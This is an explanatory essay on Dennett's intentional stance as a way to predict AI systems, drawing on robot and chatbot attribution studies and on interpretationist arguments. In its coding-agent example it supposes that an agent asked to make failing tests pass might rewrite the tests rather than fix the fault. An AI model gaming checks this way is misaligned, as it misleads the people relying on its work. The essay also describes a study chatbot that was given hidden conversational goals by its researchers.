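# The agential stance: predicting and explaining AI systems by treating them as agents

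## What it means to treat a system as an agent

The agential stance is the strategy of interpreting an AI system as an agent, something that has beliefs and goals and acts for reasons. A person who takes this stance predicts and explains what the system does in terms of its beliefs and goals. People routinely treat one another this way, a practice philosophers call folk psychology. Its application to machines comes from the work of the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024). In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) named the strategy the intentional stance and used a chess-playing computer as his first example. "Intentional" here refers to the way a belief or desire is about something, and has little to do with doing things on purpose.

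Most of the systems that now raise the question are built on language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, that engineers train on a large amount of text until it predicts well what comes next. Further training gets it to follow instructions and present a persona, a stable character such as a named assistant. An instance of a model is the trained network running on one text or conversation, and a company may run thousands of instances of one model at once. An AI agent is a system, now usually built on a language model, that takes a series of actions toward a task. A surrounding program gives the model the task, then repeatedly carries out the commands the model writes, such as opening a file or running a program, and returns the results.

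Calling a system an "AI agent" does not settle whether it has agency. In *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, the report of a symposium at the Canadian research consortium IVADO, Facal (2026) observes that people increasingly describe machines as agents of some kind. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) states that AI researchers apply the word under much looser conditions than anyone sets for human beings. These systems clearly differ from humans in at least one respect. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, note that humans still specify most of the systems' goals, and that the systems' own freedom lies in forming sub-goals and carrying out plans.

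### Three ways to predict one system

Suppose three of the forty automated tests in a programmer's project fail. She tells a coding agent, an AI system that writes and repairs software, to make them pass, and wonders what it will do over the next ten minutes.

She could start with the physical stance, which means predicting a thing from its physical make-up. The network runs on processors in a data centre, and a complete description of their electrical state, together with the laws of nature, would in principle be enough to predict the next voltages and eventually the next characters on her screen. Nobody can do that calculation for a computer because there are far too many variables, as Dennett already remarked of the machines of 1971. But the physical stance is the one to use for breakdowns. If the data centre loses power, the agent will stop halfway through a line, and she could not have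 predicted that by thinking about its program or its goals.

The programmer could start from what the makers built or trained the agent to do, which is the design stance. Anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its dial, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it, and the prediction holds unless the clock breaks. The programmer can use the agent's manual in the same way. If the makers have set the agent to ask before deleting a file and to give up after two hundred steps, she can expect it to do both. But she most wants to know which repair the agent will pick, and engineers designed only the training procedure, not the rules by which the trained network picks. From the fact that the agent will do what it was trained to do, she can predict little more than that the repair will look competent. Researchers do search inside networks for states that resemble beliefs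 or desires, but *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that those methods are too fragile for this purpose unless behaviour grounds them.

Or she could take the intentional stance and ask what the agent wants. It wants the three tests to pass, and it can see the error messages, so she predicts that it will read the messages, open the file they point to, change some code and run the tests again. She can do this in a few seconds without knowing anything about processors or training.

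A person can switch between stances toward the same system without contradiction. Dennett's chess player takes the intentional stance when playing against the machine, the design stance when redesigning it, and the physical stance when repairing it.

### The steps of the intentional stance

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes a procedure in which the predictor first decides to treat the system as a rational agent. She then works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. Finally, she predicts that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs. Because the beliefs are the ones the system ought to have, she derives them from its situation rather than looking for them inside it.

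Dennett's working rule for beliefs is to attribute all the truths that are relevant to the system's interests and that its experience so far has made available. False beliefs need a special explanation, which consists mostly of true beliefs. For example, a man may believe something false because he correctly believes that Jones told him so and that Jones is clever. For desires, someone predicting a human being starts with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, then adds whatever the person believes are the best means to those ends. The attributions of beliefs and desires depend on each other, since the predictor cannot tell which truths are relevant without knowing the interests. Dennett acknowledged this circularity in 1971 but held that three things outside the circle constrain the attributions: what the creature needs to survive, the regularities in its behavior, and the assumption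 that it is well designed.

The predictor starts by assuming that the system is ideally rational and lowers that standard as the evidence requires. She needs some assumption of rationality because a list of beliefs predicts nothing by itself. Unless she supposes that the system also believes what follows from its beliefs, at least where that matters to what it does next, she cannot rule out that it will do something utterly stupid. Describing a system in mental terms is therefore not enough to take the stance. In *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, Datteri (2026) criticizes questionnaires that ask people to choose between mentalistic and non-mentalistic descriptions of a robot on these grounds. The questionnaires capture the attribution of mental states, which is only one aspect of what Dennett described.

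A chess program illustrates these steps clearly. Rationality here means only good design relative to some weighted goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defence) and some constraints (the rules and the position on the board). The beliefs the program ought to have include the place of every piece. They may also include something about its opponent, for instance that he cannot see four moves ahead or has a weakness for trading knights against bishops. Its desires are to give mate and, meanwhile, to keep its own pieces. Suppose the opponent leaves a knight where the program could take it, but the line of play that follows would lose the program a rook. He predicts that the program will leave the knight alone. By 1971 the best programs were too complex for even their designers to predict from the program text, and Dennett thought a human player's best hope was to ask what the most rational move would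 be. This often leaves several candidates, because a typical position allows a great many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen have anything to be said for them.

The coding agent takes more work to predict. The programmer again starts by assuming that it is rational. Its beliefs should cover what it has had a chance to learn: the instruction, the files it has opened and the output of the tests it has run. They should not cover files it has never opened or what she said to a colleague over lunch. Suppose an old comment in the code wrongly states that a function counts days from zero. If the agent has read the comment and nothing that contradicts it, it ought to believe the comment, and she should expect its repair to be off by one. The comment explains how the agent came to have a false belief, and Dennett asks for this kind of explanation.

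The agent's desires are harder to determine. Dennett points out that a creature needs speech to give evidence of a desire as specific as wanting a two-egg mushroom omelette and a half bottle of chilled white Burgundy. A coding agent's most specific goal comes from someone else's words, which may not capture what that person wants. The programmer typed "make the failing tests pass" as an approximation of what she would like, which is working software. She could attribute either goal to the agent. If the fault is easy to fix, the choice makes no difference, because an agent with either goal will fix it. If the fault proves stubborn, the two goals lead to different predictions. An agent that wants working software will keep trying or report that it is stuck, while one that wants only to make the tests pass can rewrite the tests instead, which is easier.

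### What the strategy buys and what it risks

Treating a system as an agent lets an observer predict its behavior without knowing its mechanism. *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (2018) says that an observer's choice of stance depends on how informative a description is for her purposes and how much mental effort it takes. Suppose a child moves toward a bowl of sweets. An observer could study the child's physiology or the evolutionary history of a taste for sugar, but it is far quicker, and for most purposes more informative, to assume that the child wants the sweets and believes they are there. The same paper warns that the intentional stance is more open to error than the other two stances.

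The alternatives to treating a system as an agent are especially poor for language models. *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (2022) observes that the insides of AI systems became so opaque that predicting behaviour from them was no longer practical. In *do llms have beliefs*, Wilder regards the study of mechanisms as scientifically important, and adds that if talk of beliefs, desires and intentions helps people predict what models will do, they will be much better off having it in their daily dealings with them. Whether it does help is an empirical question.

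Predictions from the intentional stance are coarse. Nobody can use it to predict exactly what a stock trader will buy and sell, though one may be very confident that a particular trader will not trade utilities today. Similarly, the programmer cannot predict what names the agent will give its variables, but she can predict that it will run the tests before it reports success. Dennett counts this coarseness as a strength, because a prediction that leaves out implementation details still holds when those details change. If the company replaces the network behind the coding agent overnight, she can keep most of her expectations about what the agent will do.

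The agential stance can fit an object without helping anyone predict it. Dennett considers a lectern, which stays where it is just as it would if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to remain there. He raises this as an objection to his own view and answers that everyone already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs to match. *The Intentional Stance LLMs Edition*, a forum post, makes the same point about a hammer, which the design stance already explains. Attributing beliefs and desires is useful when it yields a prediction that the predictor did not already have.

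Even when the intentional stance yields a prediction, the prediction may fail. Dennett called such predictions "very precarious", and the first reason is that the system may not be rational enough. Like a design-stance prediction, an intentional prediction fails when something breaks. It also fails when nothing is broken but the design is weak at that point, and the stance offers no way to foresee this. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal et al., 2025) found moderate inconsistency in how language models responded when users challenged their answers, even in strong models with high accuracy on the task. It concluded that the behaviour of such models in complex real settings is hard to predict. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (Yamin, Tang et al., 2026) uses diagnosis problems to test whether models have coherent beliefs and stable preferences.

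The predictor may also be wrong about the system's goals, as with the agent that rewrites the tests. Its past behaviour often won't reveal the mistake, because that behaviour fits more than one set of goals. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a mathematical treatment, starts from the idea that there are in general many ways to interpret a given system as an agent.

Both errors are harder to notice because, when an intentional prediction fails, people first revise the beliefs or goals they attributed, and only then doubt that the person or system is rational. This is usually sensible with human beings, who may simply not have heard what was said. But it also lets a programmer explain away one failure of a coding agent after another by saying that it had not read a file or that it cared more about speed. If she can always find a belief or goal that fits afterwards, her attributions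 are no more useful for prediction than those she could make to the lectern. She can guard against this by committing to her prediction before she sees what the agent does.

Dennett argues that for treating a system as an agent to be worthwhile, an observer needs some reason to think the system is well designed for its goals, and must doubt that the physical and design stances are practical. He imagines landing on a planet full of unfamiliar moving things. If natural selection has been at work there, a visitor can assume that these things mostly do what suits their needs, and can begin to ascribe beliefs and desires to them. For a language model, the reason would have to come from training. The assumption of rationality would then be safest on tasks like those the model was trained on, and weaker on tasks less like them.

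### The name, and four claims to keep apart

"Agential stance" has no fixed usage in writing on AI. Chai and Railton use the term "agential profiles", *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) refers to systems that seem to warrant an "agential description", and many others borrow Dennett's term, "intentional stance". The idea itself comes from Dennett's. It helps to use "agential stance" for the general strategy, including versions that relax his starting assumption of ideal rationality, and to keep "intentional stance" for his own formulation.

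The stance also differs from anthropomorphism, which means attributing human characteristics, correctly or not, to something that is not human. Dennett granted that ascribing beliefs and desires to alien creatures is anthropomorphism "of a sort", but called it conceptually innocent because it carries over only rationality, perception and action. For example, a programmer can expect her agent to run the tests again without supposing that it takes pride in its work.

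People who discuss AI in agential terms tend to conflate four claims: that people take the agential stance toward AI systems, that the stance predicts those systems' behavior well, that people ought to take it, and that a system it fits really is an agent. Evidence for one of these claims is seldom evidence for another.

Macrine (2026), in *The Embodied Hijack*, writes that people describe AI systems as knowing, deciding and wanting, and continue to do so even when they know that the systems have no inner life. The popularity of the stance does not show that it works. Dennett gives astrology as an example of a popular method for predicting behaviour that does not predict it.

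We can test how well the stance predicts by comparing its forecasts with what happened. Dennett says that people are free to choose whether to adopt the stance, but that its success or failure is an objective fact. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of his position for people who work on AI safety, therefore recommends asking how well the agent model fits a given system's behaviour instead of whether the system "is" an agent. The answer may differ from task to task, and reaching it requires comparing the agent model with an alternative, such as a prediction based on the system's training.

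Whether people should take the stance depends on more than accuracy. *A Pragmatic Approach to the Intentional Stance* claims that non-experts have no other viable way to understand and predict artificial agents in everyday social settings, and that attributing intentions to these agents is ethical as long as they are transparent about how they work. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that most people's dealings with language models rest on the false assumption that the model has mental states like a person's, and that this is dangerous in itself. These positions don't quite contradict each other, because the objection is to believing something about the model's mind, and a user might make her predictions without believing it. Whether many users can separate the two is uncertain, given what Macrine reports. In *The AI-Stance*, Strasser and Wilby explore the possibility of a stance designed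 for AI.

Writers who cite Dennett disagree about the last claim, that a system the stance fits really is an agent. *Can AI systems have free will?* takes the usefulness of ascribing agency, and perhaps the impossibility of explaining the system without it, as at least good evidence that the agency is real. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the stance as a practical strategy that assumes nothing about the system's real nature. Both positions appear in Dennett's own work. In 1971 he wrote that his definition does not say that intentional systems really have beliefs and desires, only that one can explain and predict their behaviour by ascribing them. By 1981 he held that any system the strategy predicts well is a believer in the fullest sense, a form of interpretationism. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) takes the earlier, more cautious position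 and calls AI systems agents to the extent that they adapt their actions as if they had beliefs and goals.

Chai and Railton approach agency through a system's own capacities rather than through prediction. They look at whether a system can represent its surroundings, have goals, evaluate options by their expected outcomes, choose, plan, monitor itself, learn from results, and do all this largely without outside control. These capacities come in degrees. A motion-sensitive light switch has hardly any of them, while a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns the map of a room and checks for dust has enough to count as a modest agent, whether or not its owner finds it convenient to describe it as one.

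## Whether people take this stance toward machines

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short animated film of moving geometrical shapes. Viewers described the shapes as characters with beliefs and desires, which they could do without thinking that the shapes had minds. Thellman and Ziemke (2019), in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, compare this to watching Donald Duck chase two chipmunks who are stealing his popcorn. We explain the chase by his anger, even though we know he has no mental states.

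Since moving triangles are enough to prompt this stance, it is no surprise that people also talk about what a robot wants. Thellman and Ziemke regard it as settled that people commonly explain and predict what robots do in this way. But people's answers depend heavily on how researchers ask. Fiala and colleagues (2014), whose results Thellman and Ziemke recount, let people choose between saying that a robot "identified" the location of a box and that it "knew" the location. People preferred "identified" to the mental word "knew". Someone who has just described a robot's behaviour in mental terms may also deny, if asked directly, that the robot has a mind.

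De Graaf and Malle (2019) avoided this problem in *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences* by letting people explain a robot's behaviour in their own words and then examining the wording. An explanation can rely on a mental state without naming one. If someone asks why a woman took her umbrella, "because she thought it would rain" and "because it was going to rain" are both good answers. The second doesn't mention her mental state, but it explains what she did only if she believed rain was coming. The same is true of explanations of a robot's behaviour, so counting words like "thinks" and "wants" will miss some of the mental states people attribute to it. De Graaf and Malle found that people use the same kinds of explanation for robots as for one another.

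### Choosing between two descriptions

Free explanations show that people can talk about robots this way, but not whether they would prefer a mechanical description if they had one. Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, tested this preference with a questionnaire called InStance. Each of its 34 items has three photographs of the humanoid robot iCub doing something simple, such as grasping an object or turning its head. Below them is a slider with a mental explanation of the scene at one end and a mechanical explanation at the other, and participants move it toward the one they find more plausible. In one scene, iCub is playing cards with a man and leans toward his cards when he looks away. One explanation is that iCub was trying to cheat, and the other is that it was off balance for a moment.

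The 106 Italian speakers who answered online gave an average score of 40.73 on a scale from 0 (completely mechanical) to 100 (completely mental), so they leaned somewhat toward the mechanical descriptions. Scores varied widely between scenes, from about 10 for the most mechanical to about 78 for the most mental, and nine of the 34 scenes scored above 50. Of the 89 participants who had no familiarity with robots, 62 averaged below 50 and 27 averaged above it. Their individual answers tended toward the two ends of the slider, which suggests that most people picked one kind of description for a given scene.

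Marchesi and colleagues conclude that people sometimes take the intentional stance toward a robot. Their statistical test for this is weak because it compares the average score with 0, which is what someone would get by always choosing the mechanical extreme. Since the slider starts at 50, random answers would also have passed the test. The spread between scenes is much better evidence, because random answers would not put one scene at 10 and another at 78.

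People may also be more likely to describe a robot in mental terms when one person appears with it. The eleven scenes of this kind have an average score of about 54, while the 21 scenes that show nobody else, or at most an arm, average about 35. Marchesi and colleagues report no difference between social and solitary scenes, but they tested for one using correlations between answers to different scenes, which can miss a difference in averages. The pattern is only weak evidence, because the two scenes with two people average about 29, and both the photographs and the sentences offered vary from scene to scene.

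The questionnaire has no human baseline. Marchesi and colleagues tried a version with a person in place of iCub, but participants found it very strange to consider whether a human being was calibrating his motors, and they came to see the person as robotic. So nobody knows what score on this scale would count as treating iCub just like a person. Thellman et al. (2017) did compare humans and robots directly. They showed people pictures and descriptions of a human or a humanoid robot performing the same acts, such as making a fantastic cake or burning it, and asked how intentional each act was and how plausible seven types of explanation were. According to Marchesi and colleagues' summary, the ratings for humans and robots were very similar, but people were less confident in their ratings of the robot. Participants were not asked to weigh a mental description directly against a mechanical one,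 which may partly explain why the ratings were so similar.

Some people may be more inclined to take the stance than others. In *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021) ran two studies to develop a revised test that measures such differences. Age, gender, education and familiarity with robots did not predict a person's score in the original data. The 17 people familiar with robots scored a little lower than the rest (36.69 against 41.50), but they were too few to show whether the difference is real.

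### What a mental description commits someone to

A participant who moves the slider all the way to "trying to cheat" may think that iCub really wanted to win dishonestly. She may also mean it as shorthand for something in the robot's software, or she may be playing along, as she would with a cartoon. Or she may assume it to help predict what the robot will do next, without having an opinion on whether it is true.

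All of these people give the same answer, but only the first believes that the robot has the mental state. Datteri argues that researchers cannot tell from InStance whether a participant is using a mental description as a tool or reporting what she believes. They also have to assume that she is sincere, since she may like the mental description but avoid it for fear that the experimenter will laugh at her. Datteri thinks the difference between tool and belief seldom matters in the ways researchers use the questionnaire. It matters a good deal if someone cites an average score of 40 as evidence that people think robots have minds, because InStance does not provide that evidence. A low score also would not show that people refuse to predict a robot's behavior from its goals.

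Thellman and Ziemke found that researchers often confuse these questions. One example is a brain-imaging study by Chaminade and colleagues (2012), in which people played rock, paper, scissors against a human, a small humanoid robot and a random number generator. The researchers told participants that the robot had a strategy for winning. Two brain regions that are active when people think about other minds, the medial prefrontal cortex and the temporoparietal junction, responded only to the human opponent. Chaminade and colleagues concluded that people do not take the intentional stance toward an artificial opponent. Thellman and Ziemke object that the experiment varied what participants believed about their opponent's nature, which is separate from whether they explained its moves by mental states. Their objection is a good one, but the result still counts against the idea that people treat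 a robot exactly as they treat a person. Datteri notes that later imaging studies have partly revised this result.

What people believe about a machine can change how they react to it. People tend to shift their attention to where a face is looking. In experiments by Wiese and colleagues (2012), which Datteri describes, this effect was stronger when the researchers had given participants reason to think they were looking at an intentional agent, for example by telling them that a human was controlling a robotic face. But following a gaze is a reflex, and in 2019 Thellman and Ziemke knew of no evidence that believing a robot has mental states affects how people predict what it will do.

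### Predicting a robot from what it has seen

Dennett proposed the intentional stance mainly as a way to predict behaviour, but most of these studies do not ask participants to make predictions. Thellman and Ziemke recommend the false-belief task, a method from developmental psychology. A participant watches an agent see an object in one place. Someone then moves the object while the agent cannot see, and the participant has to predict where the agent will look for it. The agent's belief must be false because otherwise the participant could predict correctly just by knowing where the object is.

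In *Do You See what I See?*, Thellman and Ziemke (2020) ran this task with 155 participants, using videos of the humanoid robot Pepper. In the video, an experimenter puts a ball in one of two baskets, draws a curtain in front of the robot and silently moves the ball to the other basket. The robot is then asked where the ball is and answers by pointing with one arm. An eye tracker recorded which arm participants looked at before the robot moved, and this served as their prediction.

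When the curtain was opaque, 11 of the 13 participants with usable gaze data expected the robot to point to the old basket. They knew the ball had moved, so they were predicting from what the robot could have seen rather than from where the ball was. When the curtain was transparent, four of ten looked toward the old basket and six toward the new one, about what chance would produce. People seem to have been unsure whether a robot can see through a transparent curtain.

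Another group also saw the opaque curtain, but the baskets made distinctive noises when the experimenter opened them and dropped the ball in. Thellman and Ziemke report that all eight usable looks showed that participants expected the robot to have heard the ball move. But their account contradicts itself, because they also say the eight looks were at the left arm, which by their description of the set-up would mean participants expected the robot not to have heard it.

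Participants from the two silent versions then watched a robot whose eyesight was unlike a human's. It either pointed correctly despite the opaque curtain or failed despite the transparent one. Participants' predictions were correct 26% of the time on the first trial, 64% on the second, and around 70% on the remaining three. Thellman and Ziemke take this as evidence that people tune in to what a particular robot can perceive. But some participants may simply have learned that this robot always points to the ball, or never does, without thinking about what it sees.

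People who first read a short on-screen notice about what the robot could perceive predicted correctly 63% of the time, compared with 44% for those who did not. The sample was so small that this difference could be due to chance. The notice clearly helped only with the opaque curtain.

These numbers are small because, in a typical trial, only 38% of participants looked at either arm before the robot moved. The robot in the videos also had no working vision, so participants' predictions could not be right or wrong about what a real system saw. Even so, the results with the opaque curtain are more direct evidence than any questionnaire that people predict what a robot will do from the beliefs they attribute to it.

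### Beliefs without rationality

On Dennett's account, the participants who expected Pepper to point to the old basket assumed that the robot was rational. They reasoned that it wanted to answer correctly and believed the ball was in the old basket, so it would point there. But they could have made the same prediction using the rule that this robot points to whichever basket it last saw the ball in. Using that rule requires knowing what the robot has seen, but not assuming that it acts rationally.

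Datteri, who objects that questionnaires test only for mental states, argues that the two kinds of attribution are independent. His example is a robotic vacuum cleaner whose battery light comes on. Two observers suppose that it wants to recharge and believes that the docking station is in the kitchen. The first expects it to do whatever is most rational given those attitudes. The second relies on a rule that a robot which wants to recharge and believes the station is in a certain room will turn toward that room. Both predict that it will head for the kitchen. Their predictions may differ in other situations, because the second observer may also hold rules that have nothing to do with rationality, such as that under certain conditions the robot makes a complete turn and stops. Datteri suggests that the second observer's outlook would be a "mentalistic design stance", which combines beliefs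 and desires with the workings of a designed device. He thinks ordinary people may well take this stance toward robots, but leaves the question to experiments.

A system can also be rational without having mental states. The psychologist John Anderson developed a method called rational analysis, in which a researcher specifies a system's goal, describes its environment, makes minimal assumptions about its computational limits, and works out the best behaviour under those conditions. The method does not require the system to have desires. A thermostat, for example, has the goal of keeping a room within a temperature range whether or not it wants anything.

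The difference matters when someone has to rely on a prediction. A pedestrian who is convinced that a self-driving car wants to avoid hurting her will step onto the crossing only if she also trusts it to act sensibly on that desire. Similarly, a programmer may say that her coding agent wants the tests to pass but still expect it to do something foolish along the way. She is taking the agential stance in the broad sense, but not quite the stance Dennett described.

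InStance cannot separate these outlooks. Participants who choose "trying to cheat" may regard iCub as a rational card player or as a mechanism in which a desire to win triggers leaning. Even the two ends of the slider are less distinct than they look. When a girl points at a ball and iCub hands it to her, the mechanical option is that iCub "tracked the girl's hand movements". Datteri observes that tracking something arguably requires an internal representation that changes as the thing moves, which is already close to a mental state. Marchesi and colleagues had encountered this difficulty before the study, when they asked 14 people with philosophy degrees to rate the sentences from 0 (totally mechanistic) to 10 (totally mentalistic). The mechanical sentences averaged 4.3, near the middle of the scale, and the researchers rewrote 15 of the 35 pairs they had at that point.

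Datteri draws on an experiment by Gergely and colleagues (1995) with twelve-month-old infants to test for rationality. One group repeatedly saw a ball curve around an obstacle. The other saw the ball take the same curved path with nothing in the way. The researchers then removed the obstacle and showed the ball travelling either straight or along the curve. Infants who had seen the ball avoid an obstacle were more surprised by the curve, even though they had watched that movement before. They apparently expected the ball to take the shortest available path, whereas a rule like "this ball moves in a curve" would have led them to expect the curve.

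An adult version with robots seems possible. Researchers would need to establish which beliefs and desires participants had attributed to the robot before asking them what it will do, because people can always explain an odd move afterward by attributing a further belief. Until someone runs such a test, the evidence supports the claim that people attribute mental states to robots, but leaves open whether they take the intentional stance in Dennett's full sense.

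### From robots to chatbots

Participants in most of the robot studies saw photographs or short videos of a machine they had never encountered, but a person who uses a chatbot may exchange thousands of messages with it. For *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults talk for a month with "Day", a companion the researchers had built on a language model, then interviewed them. The participants talked with Day for about 75 hours over some 192 sessions. They did not know at first that the researchers had given Day a goal for each conversation.

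One participant said of Day that "it has a mind of its own". Participants saw more intention in Day when it persisted with a topic and kept asking how something had made them feel, and they sometimes felt pushed. When it said it was bored and changed the subject, they thought it was deliberately trying to take over the conversation. At the end, the researchers revealed Day's instructions, its goals and the profiles it had built of its users. Some participants found this empowering, while others were disenchanted by seeing how Day was controlled.

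This extends the robot results in two ways. Participants saw intentions in a system with no face or body, and they did so over weeks of use, when the novelty should have worn off. Yun's study did not offer participants a mechanical description to choose instead, so it does not overturn the lean toward mechanical descriptions that Marchesi and colleagues found. The study is also small, and its designers deliberately made Day human-like. Day's instructions did contain an agenda, so the participants who suspected one had correctly inferred something about the system from its conversation.

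Heider and Simmel's viewers presumably knew that triangles have no minds, but it may no longer be safe to assume that people who talk to chatbots think the same of them. Yun and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which one in five American adults said that some AI systems are already sentient, meaning that they can feel. Sentience is different from having beliefs and goals, but the survey shows that a substantial minority are willing to say, literally, that some AI systems have an inner life.

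### Why people do it

One explanation is that evolution favored this habit because seeing an agent where there is none usually does less harm than missing a real one. Suppose an animal hears a rustle in the grass, which may be a predator or only the wind. Let *p* be the chance that it is a predator, *C* the harm from ignoring a real predator, and *c* the harm from running when it is only the wind. The animal should run when *p* × *C* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, that is, when *p* is greater than *c* / (*c* + *C*). If being eaten is 99 times as harmful as a wasted sprint, the animal should run whenever the chance of a predator is above one in a hundred. Most of its runs will then be false alarms, but it will still be better off. Creatures with this history would often see agents where there are none, including in moving triangles.

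The argument plausibly explains where the tendency came from, but it explains little of the variation in the results. Being quick to see agents does not explain why people with plenty of time to think gave one photographed scene a score of 10 and another 78. The argument also depends on the attribution being a mistake. That may be true of the wind, but it is disputed for a chess program or a coding agent.

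Epley and colleagues give the best-known psychological account of anthropomorphism. As Marchesi and colleagues summarize it, three conditions make anthropomorphism more likely: features that call up what we know about humans, the need for social connection and efficient interaction, and individual traits or circumstances such as a need for control or loneliness. A related idea is that people understand unfamiliar things by analogy with humans because they know first-hand only what it is like to be human. If that were the main reason, familiarity with robots should make people anthropomorphize them less. The InStance scores fit this prediction, but only 17 participants were familiar with robots, so the scores hardly support it.

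Conversation could lead people to take this stance toward language models. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI*, an article for general readers, argues that talking to an AI system opens the same cognitive channel that we use to learn about other people's minds. It describes an experiment by Rebholz, Koop and Hütter (2024) in which people estimated quantities with advice from ChatGPT. They gave the advice more weight when it came with a verbal explanation or when they could ask for one, but less when the explanation suggested that the advice might be poor. The experiment shows that conversation affects how much people rely on a system. It did not measure whether they thought ChatGPT had beliefs, and an explanation is a good reason to trust advice from any source.

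Conversation can't fully explain why people take this stance, because they also take it toward triangles, which don't talk. A more basic cause may be that a thing appears to respond to what happens around it. Datteri describes an experiment by Terada and colleagues (2007) with a motorised wheelchair, which looks nothing like a person. The researchers explained Dennett's three stances to participants and let them choose one. Participants favoured the intentional stance more when the wheelchair reacted to events than when it moved in a regular cycle. Day's persistence was also a kind of responsiveness, and perhaps so was iCub's behaviour in the scenes with one other person. On this view, conversation prompts the stance especially strongly because every reply responds to what the user has just said.

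The remaining explanation is that treating machines as agents is a useful shortcut. The computer scientist John McCarthy argued in 1979 that we may need mental terms to say reasonably briefly what we know about a machine's state. In-Mind describes the habit as both a shortcut and a coping strategy for systems too opaque to understand otherwise. If this explanation is right, people should adjust or abandon the stance when it stops working. The false-belief study offers some support, because participants' predictions improved sharply once they had seen the robot act. Marchesi and colleagues also point out that people move easily between stances. For example, someone may treat a phone as a device when it beeps, but ask it why it is so stupid when its voice assistant gets a question wrong.

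That last example also shows the limits of the shortcut explanation, because the question expresses frustration and doesn't help anyone predict what the phone will do next. Loneliness is another motive that has little to do with prediction. These explanations are compatible. An old bias toward seeing agents could explain why the habit comes so readily, and responsiveness could explain which machines trigger it. Usefulness could explain why people keep taking the stance after long experience with a system, but only if it helps them predict what the system will do. In 2019 Thellman and Ziemke judged that researchers had barely begun to find out whether the stance helps people predict what robots will do.

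## Whether a system predicted this way really has beliefs and desires

Suppose the programmer's predictions about her coding agent keep coming true. She says that it wants the tests to pass and believes the fault lies in a certain file, and it does what something with that desire and that belief would do. A sceptic can accept her record and still say that she has only found a convenient way of talking. An interpretationist thinks there is nothing more to having beliefs and desires than this, and can argue as follows:

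1. A system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its behaviour well enough.
2. That hypothesis predicts the behaviour of some AI systems well enough.
3. So some AI systems have beliefs and desires.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. Experiments with AI systems can test premise 2, while premise 1 is a philosophical claim about what beliefs and desires are. The argument needs only the "if" half of premise 1, which says that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as having them predicts its behavior well. People can use the "only if" half to argue that a system lacks beliefs when those predictions are bad.

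Premise 1 depends on what counts as "well enough". Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, give three criteria. The hypothesis must be accurate, it must have power, meaning that it yields predictions across many independently specifiable circumstances, and it must be tractable, meaning that the predictions are easy to derive. If a friend buys a coffee because she wants one, atomic physics would in principle predict her movements more accurately, but nobody can use it to work out whether she will want another cup tomorrow. The hypothesis that she likes coffee is less accurate but far easier to use.

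The hypothesis that a system has beliefs and desires doesn't have to explain everything the system does. Beliefs and desires don't explain why people shiver or stumble over words, and nobody concludes from this that people have no beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald apply the same reasoning to language models. A model's training data may be the best explanation of some of its mistakes, as long as beliefs and desires explain enough of the rest of what it does.

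Philosophers who reject premise 1 usually think that a system's internal workings matter too. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, calls such theories "deep". They treat a belief as an internal state that represents the world and helps cause the system's behaviour. "Shallow" theories, including Dennett's, treat a belief as a disposition of the whole system, more like conscientiousness than like a part of the brain. One argument for the shallow view is that people in the ancient world were often right about what their neighbours believed, although they knew very little about brains. Another is that it seems possible for aliens to have beliefs without anything like a brain.

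### Real patterns and the Martian

One worry about premise 1 is that it makes beliefs depend on who is predicting. Dennett replied in *True Believers* by imagining Martians who know so much physics that they can predict everything people do from the motions of particles. They don't need the intentional stance, but Dennett argued that without it they would miss something objective. When a stockbroker orders shares, a Martian can predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. But unless it also sees that he is ordering shares, it won't notice that countless other movements, by him or another broker, would have had the same effect on the market.

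Dennett then imagines a Martian and a human competing to predict what will happen. They overhear a woman on the telephone learning that her husband will be home within the hour with his boss, and asking him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction after an immense calculation and has no idea how the human managed without one.

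In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett explained what the Martian overlooks. Data contain a pattern if some description of them is shorter than a complete list. Suppose 1,000 binary digits alternate between 0 and 1, except for twenty random errors. Instead of listing every digit, one could write "alternate, except at these places" and give the position of each error. This takes about ten binary digits per error, or 200 in all, plus a few for the rule, so the pattern exists despite the errors. With more errors, the description gets longer, and if half the digits are wrong, no pattern is left. On Dennett's view, beliefs and desires are a short description of behaviour in this sense, one that gets some things wrong but captures a great deal.

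This helps with a difficulty in the tractability criterion. Physics is tractable for a Martian, so if having beliefs depended on what an observer finds easy, the stockbroker would have beliefs for his neighbours but not for the Martian. The short description of his behaviour exists whoever is observing him. Similarly, researchers might one day find a mechanical account of a language model that is as easy to use as talk of beliefs. The model might then stop having beliefs if premise 1 depends on how well rival explanations do, but not if it depends only on whether the pattern exists. Lederman and Mahowald doubt this will happen, because they expect that predicting a network's behaviour from its internals will remain about as hard as predicting a friend's from neuroscience.

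Dennett called his position "mild realism", as Frankish notes. A critic can agree that the patterns are real and still deny that they are beliefs, and philosophers have devised several cases to support this objection.

### Thermostats and lecterns

We can predict what a thermostat will do by supposing that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes it is now at 18. Premise 1 may seem far too generous if it implies that thermostats have beliefs.

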